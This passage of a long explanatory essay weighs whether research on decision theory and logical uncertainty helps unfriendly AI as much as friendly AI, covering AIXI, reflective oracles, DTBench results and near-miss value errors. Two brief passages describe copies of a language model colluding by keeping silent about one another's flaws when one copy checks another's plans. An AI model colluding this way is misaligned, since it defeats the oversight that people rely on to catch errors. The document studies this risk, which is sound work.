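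Nesov did not think the subjects could be separated so neatly. He thought that work on decision theory had clarified what beliefs, decisions and observations are, as well as what influences a decision and therefore where in an agent to look for its preferences. People cannot write down everything they care about, so builders of a friendly AI would have to get it from them in some other way, and for that they would need to know what a preference is. Nesov concluded that decision theory was part of the theory of friendliness, and that if everyone stopped developing that theory, "we lose automatically".

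Dai's 2009 post gives this some support. Besides logical uncertainty, it names a second major open problem, which is how to translate preferences about the physical world faithfully into preferences about programs. A builder of friendly AI cannot avoid this problem, but someone who does not care much what the AI wants can do so by choosing a goal that is easy to write down.

So Nesov seems right about part of decision theory. But if the rest can't be separated from that part, work on friendliness will also produce results that help unfriendly AI, which was Dai's original worry.

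Dai answered that solving decision theory completely would still leave so many other problems that friendly AI would have only a tiny chance, unless whole brain emulation or intelligence amplification came first. Even a small increase in the chance that unfriendly AI would arrive before them could therefore outweigh the benefit. Suppose a good outcome is 30 percentage points more likely if emulation arrives before unfriendly AI. Research that makes unfriendly AI one percentage point more likely to arrive first would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 0.3 percentage points, so it would be worthwhile only if it improved the prospects of friendly AI by more than that.

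Nesov replied that more risk in the near future need not mean more risk overall. If a catastrophe is coming anyway, bringing it forward does not make it more likely, and a small chance of a permanent solution may be worth having it come sooner. But this reply works only if catastrophe is close to inevitable even after emulation. Nesov expected roughly that, because emulation would give ordinary AI researchers extra thinking time too, but Dai thought the race would be fairer by then.

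### AIXI

Dai said that getting decision theory "right enough" could be important for building a viable unfriendly AI, or at least certain types, such as those not modelled on the brain. His example was AIXI, which he thought would fail because its decision theory was wrong. People trying to make it practical did not seem to have realised this.

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learning agent, meaning one that tries to get as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published it in 2000. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations in response to its actions. A program l bits long gets a weight of 2^−l, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI drops the programs that have predicted wrongly and picks the action with the highest expected reward under the rest, assuming it will keep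 choosing this way. No computer can run this exactly, so anyone who wants to use AIXI has to approximate it.

AIXI uses a very good method of prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that if some program generates a sequence of bits exactly, the number of mistakes the method makes in predicting the sequence is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program.

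The problem with AIXI is that it assumes nothing in the world can change how it makes decisions, whereas a real AI is a physical object that the world can damage, copy or rewrite. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him.

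In one example from the LessWrong discussions, a second robot pays out only to a robot that has replaced its own code with a program that does nothing. The winning strategy is to move right and then rewrite oneself. A computable version of AIXI finds a program that does this and imitates its outputs, so it moves right and then does nothing, but it gets no reward because its own code is still there. Another participant objected that the winning robot had a designer who knew the rules, while any agent that starts out ignorant of them might accidentally ruin itself before learning them. This objection is fair, because the example shows that AIXI can fail but not that a better decision theory would save an agent in the same position.

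For a long time, the evidence that AIXI's treatment of itself causes failures was informal. Wyeth and Hutter remark that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that the most obvious repair would fail. In that repair, the agent predicts its own actions and observations together as one sequence. They describe this repair as encoding a kind of evidential decision theory, because each action changes how much weight the agent gives to each hypothesis about the world.

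Wyeth and Hutter tested the repaired agent mathematically in a very simple world, where each observation just repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the agent gives to the correct observations falls towards zero. But with a standard adjustment that makes its probabilities add up to 1, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic world. The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. They do not know whether the agent would ever pick such a sequence itself, so they have not shown that it would behave badly in practice.

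Wyeth and Hutter are more positive about a different repair, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It gives AIXI access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that can answer questions about programs even when those programs consult the oracle themselves. AIXI can then treat itself as part of the world it is learning about. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent approach and say it suggests an effective way to approximate AIXI, with a better guarantee of computability than anyone has shown for the original.

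This is good evidence for Dai's view that the work could help both sides. People trying to make AI safe improved a general design for an intelligent agent, and the improvement had nothing to do with values. The design's inventor, who now works at Google DeepMind, praised the improvement. But the improved agent still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is far from anything a careless developer could use.

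### A small field

Nesov doubted that it would matter much if a few people stopped working on decision theory, because this would hardly reduce the number of people making progress towards unfriendly AI. Dai replied that these people seemed to be a large portion of everyone trying to get decision theory right for AI, so their choices might matter more than Nesov thought.

Soares's point that rival teams would soon make the same discovery applies to mainstream research. In a field with very few researchers, nobody else may find a given result, so publishing it could bring unfriendly AI forward by much more than in mainstream research. Academic philosophers had studied causal and evidential decision theory for decades, but they were not mainly trying to design an AI. But having so few researchers also makes each result more valuable to friendly AI, since nobody else is likely to supply it.

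It also matters who would use the results. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of giving a random AI project on the verge of destroying the world results that would make its AI safe. He expected the results to help only a project that was already far more concerned about safety than any he could see. A careless project could use whatever made its system work better and ignore the rest.

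### Some topics are more dual-use than others

In a 2011 discussion, Dai called a topic "dual use" if it was equally applicable to building unfriendly AI, and "single use" if it was not. Logical uncertainty seemed dual use to him, and so did decision theory, but "to a lesser extent".

A plausible reason for this order is that any reasoner with limited time has to form beliefs about calculations it has not finished, whether it is designing an engine or looking for a proof. A good theory of how to do this could be useful to almost any AI project. Updateless decision theory, by contrast, differs from the older theories mainly when other agents can predict or copy the AI, and an AI might become very capable before this happens often.

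The Löbian obstacle probably matters more to friendly AI than to unfriendly AI, because it blocks an AI whose designers insist on proof that its successors will be safe. Without that requirement, designers can let the AI build whatever successor seems to work. An unfriendly AI might also benefit from a guarantee that its successors will share its goals, but its builders can switch it on without one.

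This fits another commenter's remark to Dai in the workshop thread that some ways of developing decision theory might help friendly AI more than unfriendly AI. He did not say which ones, but suggested someone Dai could ask. He also praised Dai's caution, because he thought people might be unable to engineer general AI without first solving self-reference and logical uncertainty.

### Whether powerful AI needs explicit theory

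Dai's argument assumes that builders of powerful AI would use explicit principles of reasoning. Decision theory has a very different effect if they can succeed by trial and error.

| How people could build powerful AI | Effect on unfriendly AI | Effect on friendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only with the theory | Makes it possible | Makes it possible, if someone also solves the problem of values |
| With or without the theory, but faster with it | Arrives sooner | Arrives sooner, with a better understood design |
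| By trial and error, but safely only with the theory | Little | Essential |
| By trial and error, and safely | Little | Little |

If general intelligence requires a decision theory, Dai has a very strong case for waiting, since unfriendly AI cannot arrive until someone works the theory out. But humans are evidence that it doesn't. They evolved without anyone understanding probability theory, let alone Newcomb's problem, and people who give opposite answers to Newcomb's problem can be equally good at science or business. Evolution took a very long time, however, so a theory might still help engineers.

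People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought decision theory would help engineers a lot. Soares compared it to the law of gravity. Designing a rocket is very different from discovering the law, but it is much easier for someone who knows it. He meant this as a reason to do the research, because people who understand what they are building can plan ahead and find the causes of problems. But the theory would be just as useful to engineers who do not care whether their AI is friendly.

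Soares accepted this drawback when Dai later asked him how he weighed the danger of helping people build unfriendly AI. He said a good formal understanding of logical uncertainty would quite likely bring powerful AI sooner, but he would still rather have ten years and systems built on solid foundations than twenty years and systems built from "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". Since he expected unfriendly AI by default, he thought the research would mostly make losses happen sooner rather than turn wins into losses, and that it would create some wins.

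He and Dai therefore agreed that logical uncertainty was dual-use, but disagreed about how much time to give up for a better foundation. If some other rescue has a 1% chance of turning up each year, cutting the time available from twenty years to ten lowers the chance of a rescue from about 18% to just under 10%. The foundations would have to raise the chance of success by about nine percentage points to compensate. That could be worthwhile for someone who thinks AI built without them will almost certainly be unfriendly, but not for Dai, who thought friendly AI had only a tiny chance even if decision theory were completely solved.

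The trade also depends on developers using the foundations once they exist. When Dai asked Soares his question, he mentioned that mainstream AI might succeed through trial and error and make the institute's work irrelevant. Developers have trained today's leading systems on data without first solving any of these problems, so the theory has had much less chance to help either side than Dai feared or Soares hoped.

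## What became of the worry about decision theory

Dai feared that progress in decision theory would bring unfriendly AI closer. The research continued after 2012, mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and AI became far more capable over the same years.

### What the research produced

Reflective oracles, which date from 2015, are one of three results that became well known. These hypothetical devices fixed a limitation of AIXI by letting an idealised agent reason about other agents as powerful as itself.

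In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the institute published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A computer could run it in principle, but far too slowly for practical use.

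Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in a 2017 paper, developed the timeless and updateless theories further. It shares their idea that an agent chooses the output of every copy or simulation of its decision procedure. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion between people at MIRI and Open Philanthropy, functional decision theory is a family of theories, and the paper describes it as one theory because it was written for mainstream philosophers. An engineer would still have to choose one of these theories and find a way to compute it.

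Searches turn up no published account of anyone using these three results to build a highly capable AI system. Someone may still have done so, since companies keep many methods secret and an engineer can borrow an idea without citing it. The closest work is on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator developed partly to handle environments containing predictors. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the theory to learning agents and uses Newcomb's problem as an example. The advantage claimed in the title is robustness, which safety researchers would want at least as much as anyone else.

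Some of the theory found a use in overseeing AI. During an online discussion of how rarely AI companies mentioned decision theory, a participant did a quick search of Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites and found only one result, an Anthropic paper. The paper tested whether language models take one box in Newcomb's problem, because the answer might matter when one copy of a model checks another copy's plans. A model that reasons evidentially could treat its own silence about a flaw as evidence that other copies will keep silent about its flaws. Another participant said that safety staff at AI companies brought up this kind of collusion fairly often in private.

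Dai has also recalled that Yudkowsky held back timeless decision theory so that he could use it to test research ability. Yudkowsky dropped hints about the theory, but by Dai's account nobody at the institute got very close until Dai posted his own. This suggests that keeping quiet could have delayed the field considerably, although another researcher thought similar ideas would have become popular anyway once people started thinking about digital minds. Even so, that delay would probably have had little effect on when capable AI arrived, because the people building it were working on something else.

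### Why trained models did not need the theory

Developers train a large language model to predict text by repeatedly making small changes to billions of numbers in a network so that its predictions improve. They then often use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward on tasks such as writing a working program. Nobody has to write down a rule for how the system should make decisions. If some way of reasoning helps the model predict text or earn rewards, training can produce it without anyone understanding it.

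The other possibility would have been hard to rule out in 2012. Many people then thought that general intelligence might have a fairly simple core, and decision theory was an obvious place to look for it. Even on that view, the theory might have been only loosely connected to the finished machine. *Indirect decision theory* argues that a superintelligent AI probably won't just calculate the expected value of each possible action and take the best one, since it may also have to think about how to think. Understanding decision theory might still help people see how a mixture of rules of thumb and goal-seeking parts forms a system that pursues a goal.

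The strongest form of the worry, that nobody could build powerful AI without the theory, looks wrong for the systems built so far. In the model of the race, *b* is the help each result gives to unfriendly AI, and it has been close to zero. But *a*, the help to friendly AI, may have been close to zero for the same reason, so a low *b* doesn't show that the research was worthwhile. Engineers who never write down a decision rule can't replace it with a better one, however much they care about safety.

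Dai's judgement that decision theory helps friendly and unfriendly AI about equally therefore remains mostly untested. If both effects were tiny, he lost little by stopping, and the people who continued did little harm beyond using years they could have spent on other work. The papers are still available, and an AI that designs its own successors may find more use for them than human engineers did.

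### How well models reason about these problems

Language models have meanwhile become good at decision theory. The main evidence comes from a set of questions, now called DTBench, that the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released in 2024. The questions are about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents, such as its copies, will do.

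The current version has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, such as questions about what a particular theory recommends in a given case. The other 130 are about a model's own attitudes, for example whether it recommends taking one box, and don't count towards the score. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions himself, and a second expert checked every answer. Random guessing would get 40% right.

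Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that by August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the test right. Adjusted for guessing, that is about 97% of the way from chance to a perfect score, so the test can hardly distinguish the best models any more.

DTBench scores also correlate with results on TextArena, which was used as a measure of general ability. The correlation was 0.98 among Anthropic's models and 0.87 among OpenAI's, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so this can't show that general ability causes the skill DTBench tests. But the correlation would be expected if models gain that skill as the rest of their reasoning improves, and in that case an unfriendly AI could acquire it without its builders doing any decision theory.

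One complication is that people did do the research, and models have probably been trained on it. Most of the test questions were original, so a model could not have just memorized the answers, but it could have learned the concepts from philosophy papers and years of public argument on LessWrong. If so, the research did reach AI developers, as a very small part of their training data. Nobody knows how much worse models would be at DTBench without that text, and a developer would have to train a model without it to find out.

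Knowing what each theory recommends is also easier than knowing which theory is right. DTBench makes up a fifth of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues built to measure reasoning on questions that experiments can't easily answer. Another fifth tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent, and three fifths test how closely its ratings of philosophical and strategic arguments match an expert's. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the whole index, where the estimated ceiling is about 91. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

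The index's purpose is close to the old idea of differential progress. Its makers hope to improve the skills AI needs for reducing risk, such as reasoning about how to govern and align AI, before the skills that make it dangerous. They now want AI systems to be good at decision theory, which Dai stopped working on because it might help unfriendly AI.

### Which theory models prefer

On the attitude questions, more capable models are more likely to side with evidential decision theory against causal decision theory, a trend that nobody seems to have intended. Oesterheld and colleagues reported this first, and Anthropic later found the same in its own tests of Claude Opus 4.7. The correlation between skill on DTBench and rejecting causal answers is 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's, and about 0.8 across all the models tested.

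One possible explanation is that all models favor the same theory, and the better ones are just better at working out what it recommends. The researchers checked this by grouping skill questions and attitude questions about the same scenario. General skill still predicted a model's attitude after they controlled for how well it understood that scenario, so better understanding probably doesn't fully explain the difference in attitudes. Others have suggested that Anthropic trains on more text from LessWrong, or that other companies train their models on Claude's answers, but there is little evidence for either suggestion yet.

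"Evidential" may also be the wrong label. DTBench mostly doesn't distinguish evidential decision theory from functional or updateless decision theory, because they give the same answer to nearly all its questions. Cooper reviewed 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer and found that the theories recommended the same thing on 13 of them, so the model was not simply following functional decision theory in those cases. The preference is clearer when researchers ask models directly. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100.

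These statements depend a good deal on the wording of the question. In another informal test, Fable took both boxes by default and one box when the prompt told it to ignore what most philosophers think. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal poll of chatbots, found that ChatGPT was more confident about Newcomb's problem than about another puzzle in one conversation, and less confident in the next.

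Further training can also change a model's attitude. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, by reinforcement learning in games resembling a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the purely evidential option to the purely causal one, and 2 moved the other way.

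A plausible reason is that ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the reward that followed it. Take the game in which each copy can either take $1 or give the other $3. Suppose the other copy gives in a fraction q of the training games, and its choice in each game is independent of the first copy's. Then taking earns an average of 1 + 3q dollars and giving earns 3q. Taking looks better by $1 whatever q is, so training pushes both copies towards taking, although they would each earn more if both gave. More surprisingly, the lesson spread from the games to abstract questions about philosophy.

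The Kimi result makes decision theory look more useful for friendly AI than the skill scores do. A developer can apparently change which theory a model favours without meaning to, and the model's other abilities won't necessarily correct it. Anyone who wants to notice the change or judge whether it is bad needs to know some decision theory.

### Cooperation between similar models

A model may state a preference for a decision theory without acting on it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine language models behave in a prisoner's dilemma when told how similar they are to the other player. The stated similarity ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and each model made every decision ten times. When the prompt did not include a similarity figure, every model except the older GPT-4o refused to cooperate essentially every time.

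| Model | What happened as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Went from never cooperating to always cooperating, which they reached somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most, in 70% of runs, at 80% similarity, then fell back to never |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperated |
| GPT-4o | Mixed its choices throughout, cooperating slightly more often as similarity rose |

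The models' written reasoning suggests that most of the cooperation was selfish. They rarely mentioned the welfare of both players, but they increasingly argued that a similar player would make the same choice. Even at 100% similarity, GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that its own choice couldn't affect, as in causal decision theory.

Several models treated the similarity score as the probability p that the other player would make the same choice as they did. The better choice then depends on what the other player does the rest of the time. In the game with $1 and $3, if the other player takes the rest of the time, giving is worth 3p dollars and taking is worth $1, so giving is better when p is above one third. If the other player instead does the opposite the rest of the time, giving is still worth 3p dollars but taking is worth p + 4(1 − p) dollars,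 so p has to be above two thirds. The models usually made the first assumption and occasionally the second.

Kundu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formal theory. An agent considering a change of strategy assumes that each similar player will make the same change with probability b. At b = 0 this is standard game theory, where the agent assumes that no one else changes. At b = 1 the players behave as exact copies and choose the strategy that is best for all of them if they all adopt it. More reasoning effort brought the models' behaviour closer to this theory. The researchers fitted the theory to existing AI systems, whereas Dai had expected theory to come first and help people build AI.

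However, some of the cooperation was poorly reasoned. Gemini and Claude also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. With ten runs per decision, small differences between models mean little. Cooperation between copies also isn't always desirable, since it could stop one copy from reporting another's mistakes.

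### What the researchers said it was for

Whether the research failed depends on what it was supposed to do. Rob Bensinger, in *Comment on decision theory* (2018), denied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked, was trying to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". Its researchers studied the subject because puzzles about counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination showed that nobody properly understood good reasoning. He thought that without that understanding, developers who built a system by trial and error would be "flying blind", unable to predict which designs would be safe.

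Bensinger quoted a more mathematical version from Soares. Let Q be the set of actions an AI could take next, and let f be a function that scores each action by how good the universe would be if the AI took it. The AI's task is to find an action for which f is large. It usually can't calculate f exactly, so it needs a way to handle logical uncertainty. Decision theory is needed to define f, because "if the AI takes this action" has more than one meaning. In Newcomb's problem, one version of f holds the contents of the boxes fixed while the action changes, and another lets the prediction change as well. Different actions score highest under the two versions.

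On this account, a model's 98% score on DTBench does not achieve the institute's goal. Defenders of the research have said they would be happy for good reasoning to arise in an AI by accident, so long as the system ended up safe and reliable. But they wanted the theory to help people understand the system, and a high score does not show how the model arrived at its answers. On the same account, though, the research looks less successful than its defenders hoped, because developers went ahead with the opaque, trial-and-error methods that Bensinger wanted them to avoid.

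Dai, who doubted that humans could settle decision theory and wanted AI to be able to repair its own, gave a different account in 2019. He hoped the research would show what kinds of mistakes an AI with a flawed decision procedure might make, and whether and how people can make real progress on a philosophical question like this.

A reader objected that if people can't check an AI's decision theory for flaws, they can't trust the AI to repair those flaws either. Dai answered that nobody had a formal definition of such a flaw, and that any definition might itself be flawed. He compared the problem to factoring a large number, where looking for a good algorithm is much easier than finding the factors by hand. This only partly answers the objection, because anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying, and no equally simple check exists for a decision theory.

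The reception of functional decision theory supports Dai's doubts about settling the matter. A philosophy journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper even though the referee who wrote *On Functional Decision Theory* had recommended letting them revise it again. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes an agent who must choose between two boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. A highly reliable predictor puts a bomb in the left-hand box if it expects the agent to take the right-hand one, and the agent can see that it has done so. Functional decision theory still recommends the left-hand box, because an agent whose procedure chose left would almost certainly have found no bomb and saved $100. The critique calls this absurd because the agent knows it will burn to death. A supporter can reply that agents who follow the theory will almost never face the bomb. Neither side has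 made an arithmetic mistake, so better calculation won't end the dispute.

More recently, Dai has said that decision theory is useful for alignment mainly because it shows how hard the subject is, and how unlikely people are to get it right without pausing AI development. This would be an unusually safe use of the research, since evidence that a problem is hard doesn't help anyone build an AI.

### The 2025 criticism

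In 2025 Dai criticised the priority that AI safety researchers had given to decision theory. He blamed Yudkowsky's early influence for the belief that metaethics was solved, that the question of values could wait, and that decision theory was therefore the most important open philosophical problem in the field. Dai said he had argued against this, but perhaps not hard enough, because he had benefited from it. The community treated his existing ideas about decision theory as centrally important. He also thought alignment researchers had been too confident that they could solve philosophical problems while building a friendly AI.

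Kosoy replied that setting metaethics against decision theory was the wrong way to divide the problem. She argued that people need a theory of agents, which has to cover both values and decisions. One can't say much about an agent's values without looking at how they function in its mind, or about its decisions without asking what they are for. Nesov had made a similar case to Dai years earlier.

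Another participant answered that the subjects are distinct. Two AIs might each know exactly what they want and still have to work out how to divide the resources of space when each can threaten the other with war. Answering that question requires decision theory, and knowing more about either AI's values would not be enough.

Kosoy's position allows a different separation. She distinguished a theory of what humans want from a general theory of what it means for anything to want something, comparing the first to the shape of Africa and the second to the laws by which continents form. She expected the general theory to be fairly simple and the human one to be complicated. For Dai's purposes, the general theory would be dual-use, because it would apply to an AI with any goal. The details of what humans want would be much less useful to someone who didn't care whether the AI was friendly.

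## Ethics and metaethics as safe topics

Dai made an exception for ethics, metaethics and metaphilosophy because he thought people could make progress in them without helping anyone build an unfriendly AI.

### What an AI builder would get from them

Muehlhauser explained in 2011 why the builders of a friendly AI would need moral philosophy. If an AI is going to determine the future of the galaxy, somebody has to answer questions of applied ethics, such as whether it should protect animals and whether it should treat a growing human population as good. The AI will also face moral questions its builders never thought of, so it needs a general rule for answering them. Normative ethics is the search for such a rule. One candidate is classical utilitarianism, the view that an agent should bring about the greatest possible balance of happiness over suffering.

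A builder who adopted this rule would have a goal, but it might be the wrong one. Metaethics would explain what makes such a rule correct, if anything does.

Mistakes in that account could change what the AI does. Yudkowsky identified "right" with the ideal morality he would hold if he had heard all the arguments, so far as the result was coherent. Dai objected that human morality might not be coherent when extrapolated this way. In that case, "right" would refer to nothing, and an AI that relied on Yudkowsky's definition would have no target.

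Muehlhauser preferred a theory in which morality is the practice of encouraging desires that tend to fulfil other desires and discouraging desires that tend to thwart them. This may work among humans, who can change one another's desires only a little. But Dai pointed out that a superintelligent AI could change every desire on Earth, while it might be unable to change those of another superintelligence built by aliens. He hoped the theory did not imply that the AI should change his desires to suit the alien one.

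Yudkowsky asked how a computer program would list all the "reasons for action" that philosophers talk about. Muehlhauser answered that it would have to study the minds of the creatures it met scientifically and work out their motives. But this does not settle whose motives should count. Another participant said that no reason would motivate every possible agent, and that an AI trying to list the reasons that would motivate each possible agent would never finish.

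### Why Dai called them single-use

Suppose an AI's only goal is to make paper clips, and philosophers discover that friendship contributes more to a good life than anyone had realised. The discovery would not help the AI mine iron or design a faster factory, nor would it help the AI's builders make it more intelligent. But a theory of logical uncertainty could help the AI plan its factories. The builders of a friendly AI would use both the discovery about friendship and the theory of logical uncertainty.

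In the model of the race, the discovery about friendship has a positive *a* and a *b* of zero, so it doesn't change the deadline for unfriendly AI. By this measure it can never do harm, and the only worry is that the time might have been better spent on something else. A participant in the 2011 discussion similarly thought people should probably not do public research on building powerful AI, but saw no reason not to involve as many good researchers as possible in metaethics and moral psychology.

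Moral psychology is a doubtful member of that pair, because an AI with any goal could use knowledge of how people form moral judgements to manipulate them. Some of ethics also overlaps with decision theory. Suppose two AIs both refrain from occupying many star systems, one because it thinks occupying them would be wrong and the other because it expects restraint to benefit it in its dealings with other civilisations. An AI with any goal could use the second one's reasoning. Dai's work on metaethics concentrated on what one should value, and his claim is convincing for that part of ethics. He left aside morality in the sense of cooperation and compromise, where a theory of fair bargaining, for example, would be much less safe.

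### Transferring values and keeping them stable

Dai applied the same test in 2013, when he disagreed with Yudkowsky about what would most delay friendly AI. He put value transfer (getting the right values into an AI) ahead of stable self-improvement because it seemed harder, builders would certainly have to solve it, and work on it was less useful for building unfriendly AI.

Builders might avoid the problem of stability if, as Dai suggested, the AI passed its values to a new successor only a few times. Suppose each transfer has the same chance of corrupting the values, and the builders want a 95% chance that the values survive. They can accept a 1% risk per transfer if there are five transfers, but only about a 1 in 20 billion risk if there are a billion. But a careless rival might improve itself faster.

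This work seems less useful for unfriendly AI, but it still has some use. A paper-clip AI could use a general method of passing on values to make its successors share its goal. It wouldn't need to find out what humans value, but people outside friendly AI research also want to know that. One participant in the 2011 discussion proposed a toy version of the problem, in which a program watches many games of Pac-Man and infers that Pac-Man likes fruit and goes without it only to avoid dying. A program that could do this for people would be useful to advertisers. OpenAI researchers who trained a language model on human judgements in 2019 considered such methods important for capability as well as safety.

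### Whether resources would help

Dai added that ethics and metaethics "are not really things you can throw resources at". A topic with a *b* of zero is still a poor use of money if the money produces no results.

Yudkowsky had a similar view of how progress happens in metaethics, but he was far more optimistic. He thought that finding a good answer mostly meant clearing up confusions, each of which could take people decades or seconds. He believed he had already cleared up the main ones, and told Muehlhauser that spending years on them did not seem like a good idea. Muehlhauser wanted to solve the problems in 15 years instead of 20, but he expected more than 99% of philosophers to carry on as before.

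Dai's caveat has some support from academic philosophy, where many people have been paid to think about ethics for a long time and still disagree about the basics. However, most of them weren't trying to write instructions for a machine, and nobody has spent much on that. One participant in a recent discussion complained that AI companies, together worth trillions of dollars, had almost no professional philosophers overseeing their alignment teams. He compared this to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists, though he admitted that the comparison was imperfect because philosophers lack the settled body of knowledge that physicists have.

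### Whether friendly AI needs metaethics

Some people doubted that friendly AI had to wait for metaethics. One commenter told Muehlhauser that people might get normative and applied ethics right without it, as they often seem to in ordinary life. Another thought Yudkowsky was trying to solve the whole problem of an ultimate AI's morality at once. He would have preferred research on moral rules for less powerful systems, mainly to avoid bad failures, and he expected this to grow into an academic field. He conceded that it would help only if AI developed slowly, with a hundred years rather than five between mechanical kittens and a dangerous superintelligence.

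A more recent version of this view starts from intent alignment, which means getting an AI to try to do what its users want. If people can build such an AI, they don't need to know the final answer to ethics first. They can tell it to keep them safe and informed, then work on ethics for as long as they like, perhaps with its help. Christiano's hope that an AI might only need to respect people's short-term preferences is an example of this view.

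This would make metaethics less urgent but not irrelevant, because intent alignment lets people give an AI a goal but doesn't tell them which goal to choose. They also have to remain willing and able to change their minds. If the owners of the first such AI are confident in a mistaken moral theory, or want power for themselves, the AI will help them act on that. One critic thought it was growing more likely by the day that powerful people would align AI to themselves and use it to rule everyone else permanently. Better arguments about ethics would not necessarily change those people's minds.

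### Near misses

So far, "safe" has meant that a topic does not help unfriendly AI arrive sooner. Research on ethics could do harm in another way, by producing a near miss, an AI whose goals are close to good ones but wrong in a way that makes the outcome worse than an indifferent AI would.

A sign error is the simplest case. Let V be a function that scores every possible future by how good it is for people and other creatures that can feel. The best future scores 100, the worst scores −100, and a future without anyone in it scores 0. A friendly AI maximises V and brings about the future that scores 100. A paper-clip AI ignores V and kills everyone. If it creates no suffering creatures of its own, the future scores about 0. If somebody building the friendly AI puts a minus sign in the wrong place, the AI maximises −V and brings about the future that scores −100.

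The sign error is so harmful because the AI's goal is based on what people care about. If its builders' theory included pain but not loneliness, the AI would cause pain but have no reason to make anyone lonely, whereas a better theory that included loneliness would lead it to cause that too.

Tomasik gives a real example of a sign error in written instructions. In 2016 the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign received an email, supposedly from Google, telling him to change his password. A campaign employee who checked the email meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The attackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

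Most near misses would not be sign errors. In Tomasik's other main example, people tell an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety. Each mind would suffer much less than after a sign error, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering. Another participant in these discussions imagined an AI that wrongly believed certain programs to be conscious and built a utopia with nobody in it. He noted that this near miss would be no worse than extinction.

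Which moral theory is safest depends on the mistake, as Tomasik points out:

| What the AI's theory counts | If the sign is reversed | If the AI misjudges which minds are happy |
|---|---|---|
| Only happiness | Prevents happiness, but has no reason to cause suffering | Creates many minds that may suffer |
| Only suffering | Causes as much suffering as it can | Has no reason to create minds |
| Both | Causes as much suffering as it can | Creates many minds that may suffer |

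Research in ethics would reduce mistakes about which minds are happy, but it would not prevent sign errors, which are engineering mistakes. Builders could guard against sign errors by using error-correcting memory, or by having several teams write the goals independently and comparing the results.

### How much risk is too much

On the scale from −100 to 100, the danger of a sign error is a weak argument against improving the theory. Suppose a better theory raises the result from 50 to 100 if the sign is right and lowers it from −50 to −100 if the sign is wrong. The better theory then improves the average result if the sign is more likely to be right than wrong.

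Tomasik's argument is stronger because he is mainly concerned with suffering, and an AI could add far more suffering than it could remove. He supposes that an ordinary future would contain a millionth of the possible suffering. An AI that successfully opposed suffering could remove at most that millionth, but the same AI with a sign error, which would make it promote suffering, would create nearly all the rest. On these figures, giving the AI a concern for suffering increases expected suffering if the chance of a sign error is more than one in a million. The problem is much smaller for somebody who mostly wants more happiness, because an ordinary future would contain so little of the possible happiness that a sign error could not remove much.

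Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic, and he suspects that concern for suffering does good overall, at least among people who might research such problems. He is less sure about writing it into an AI. He also expects the risk of near misses to rise and then fall as alignment research progresses. Without any research, nobody points AI towards human values, so it cannot narrowly miss them, while perfect research would prevent any miss. The risk is highest somewhere in between, and no one knows whether the world has passed that point. Tomasik is also unsure whether near misses cause more suffering than indifferent AI. A paper-clip AI might simulate creatures in agony because the results were useful, whereas an AI with nearly human values might refuse to do that.

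Dai had made a similar argument by describing possible AI designs as points in a space. A team trying to build a friendly AI will land somewhere near that target, and Dai thought the designs with outcomes worse than extinction cluster there. A team that ignores friendliness would be less likely to build one of them. He thought extracting values from humans automatically was riskier than writing them down by hand, though another participant did not find this obvious. If Dai was right, the value transfer work he wanted to put first may be safer than stability work by one measure and more dangerous by another.

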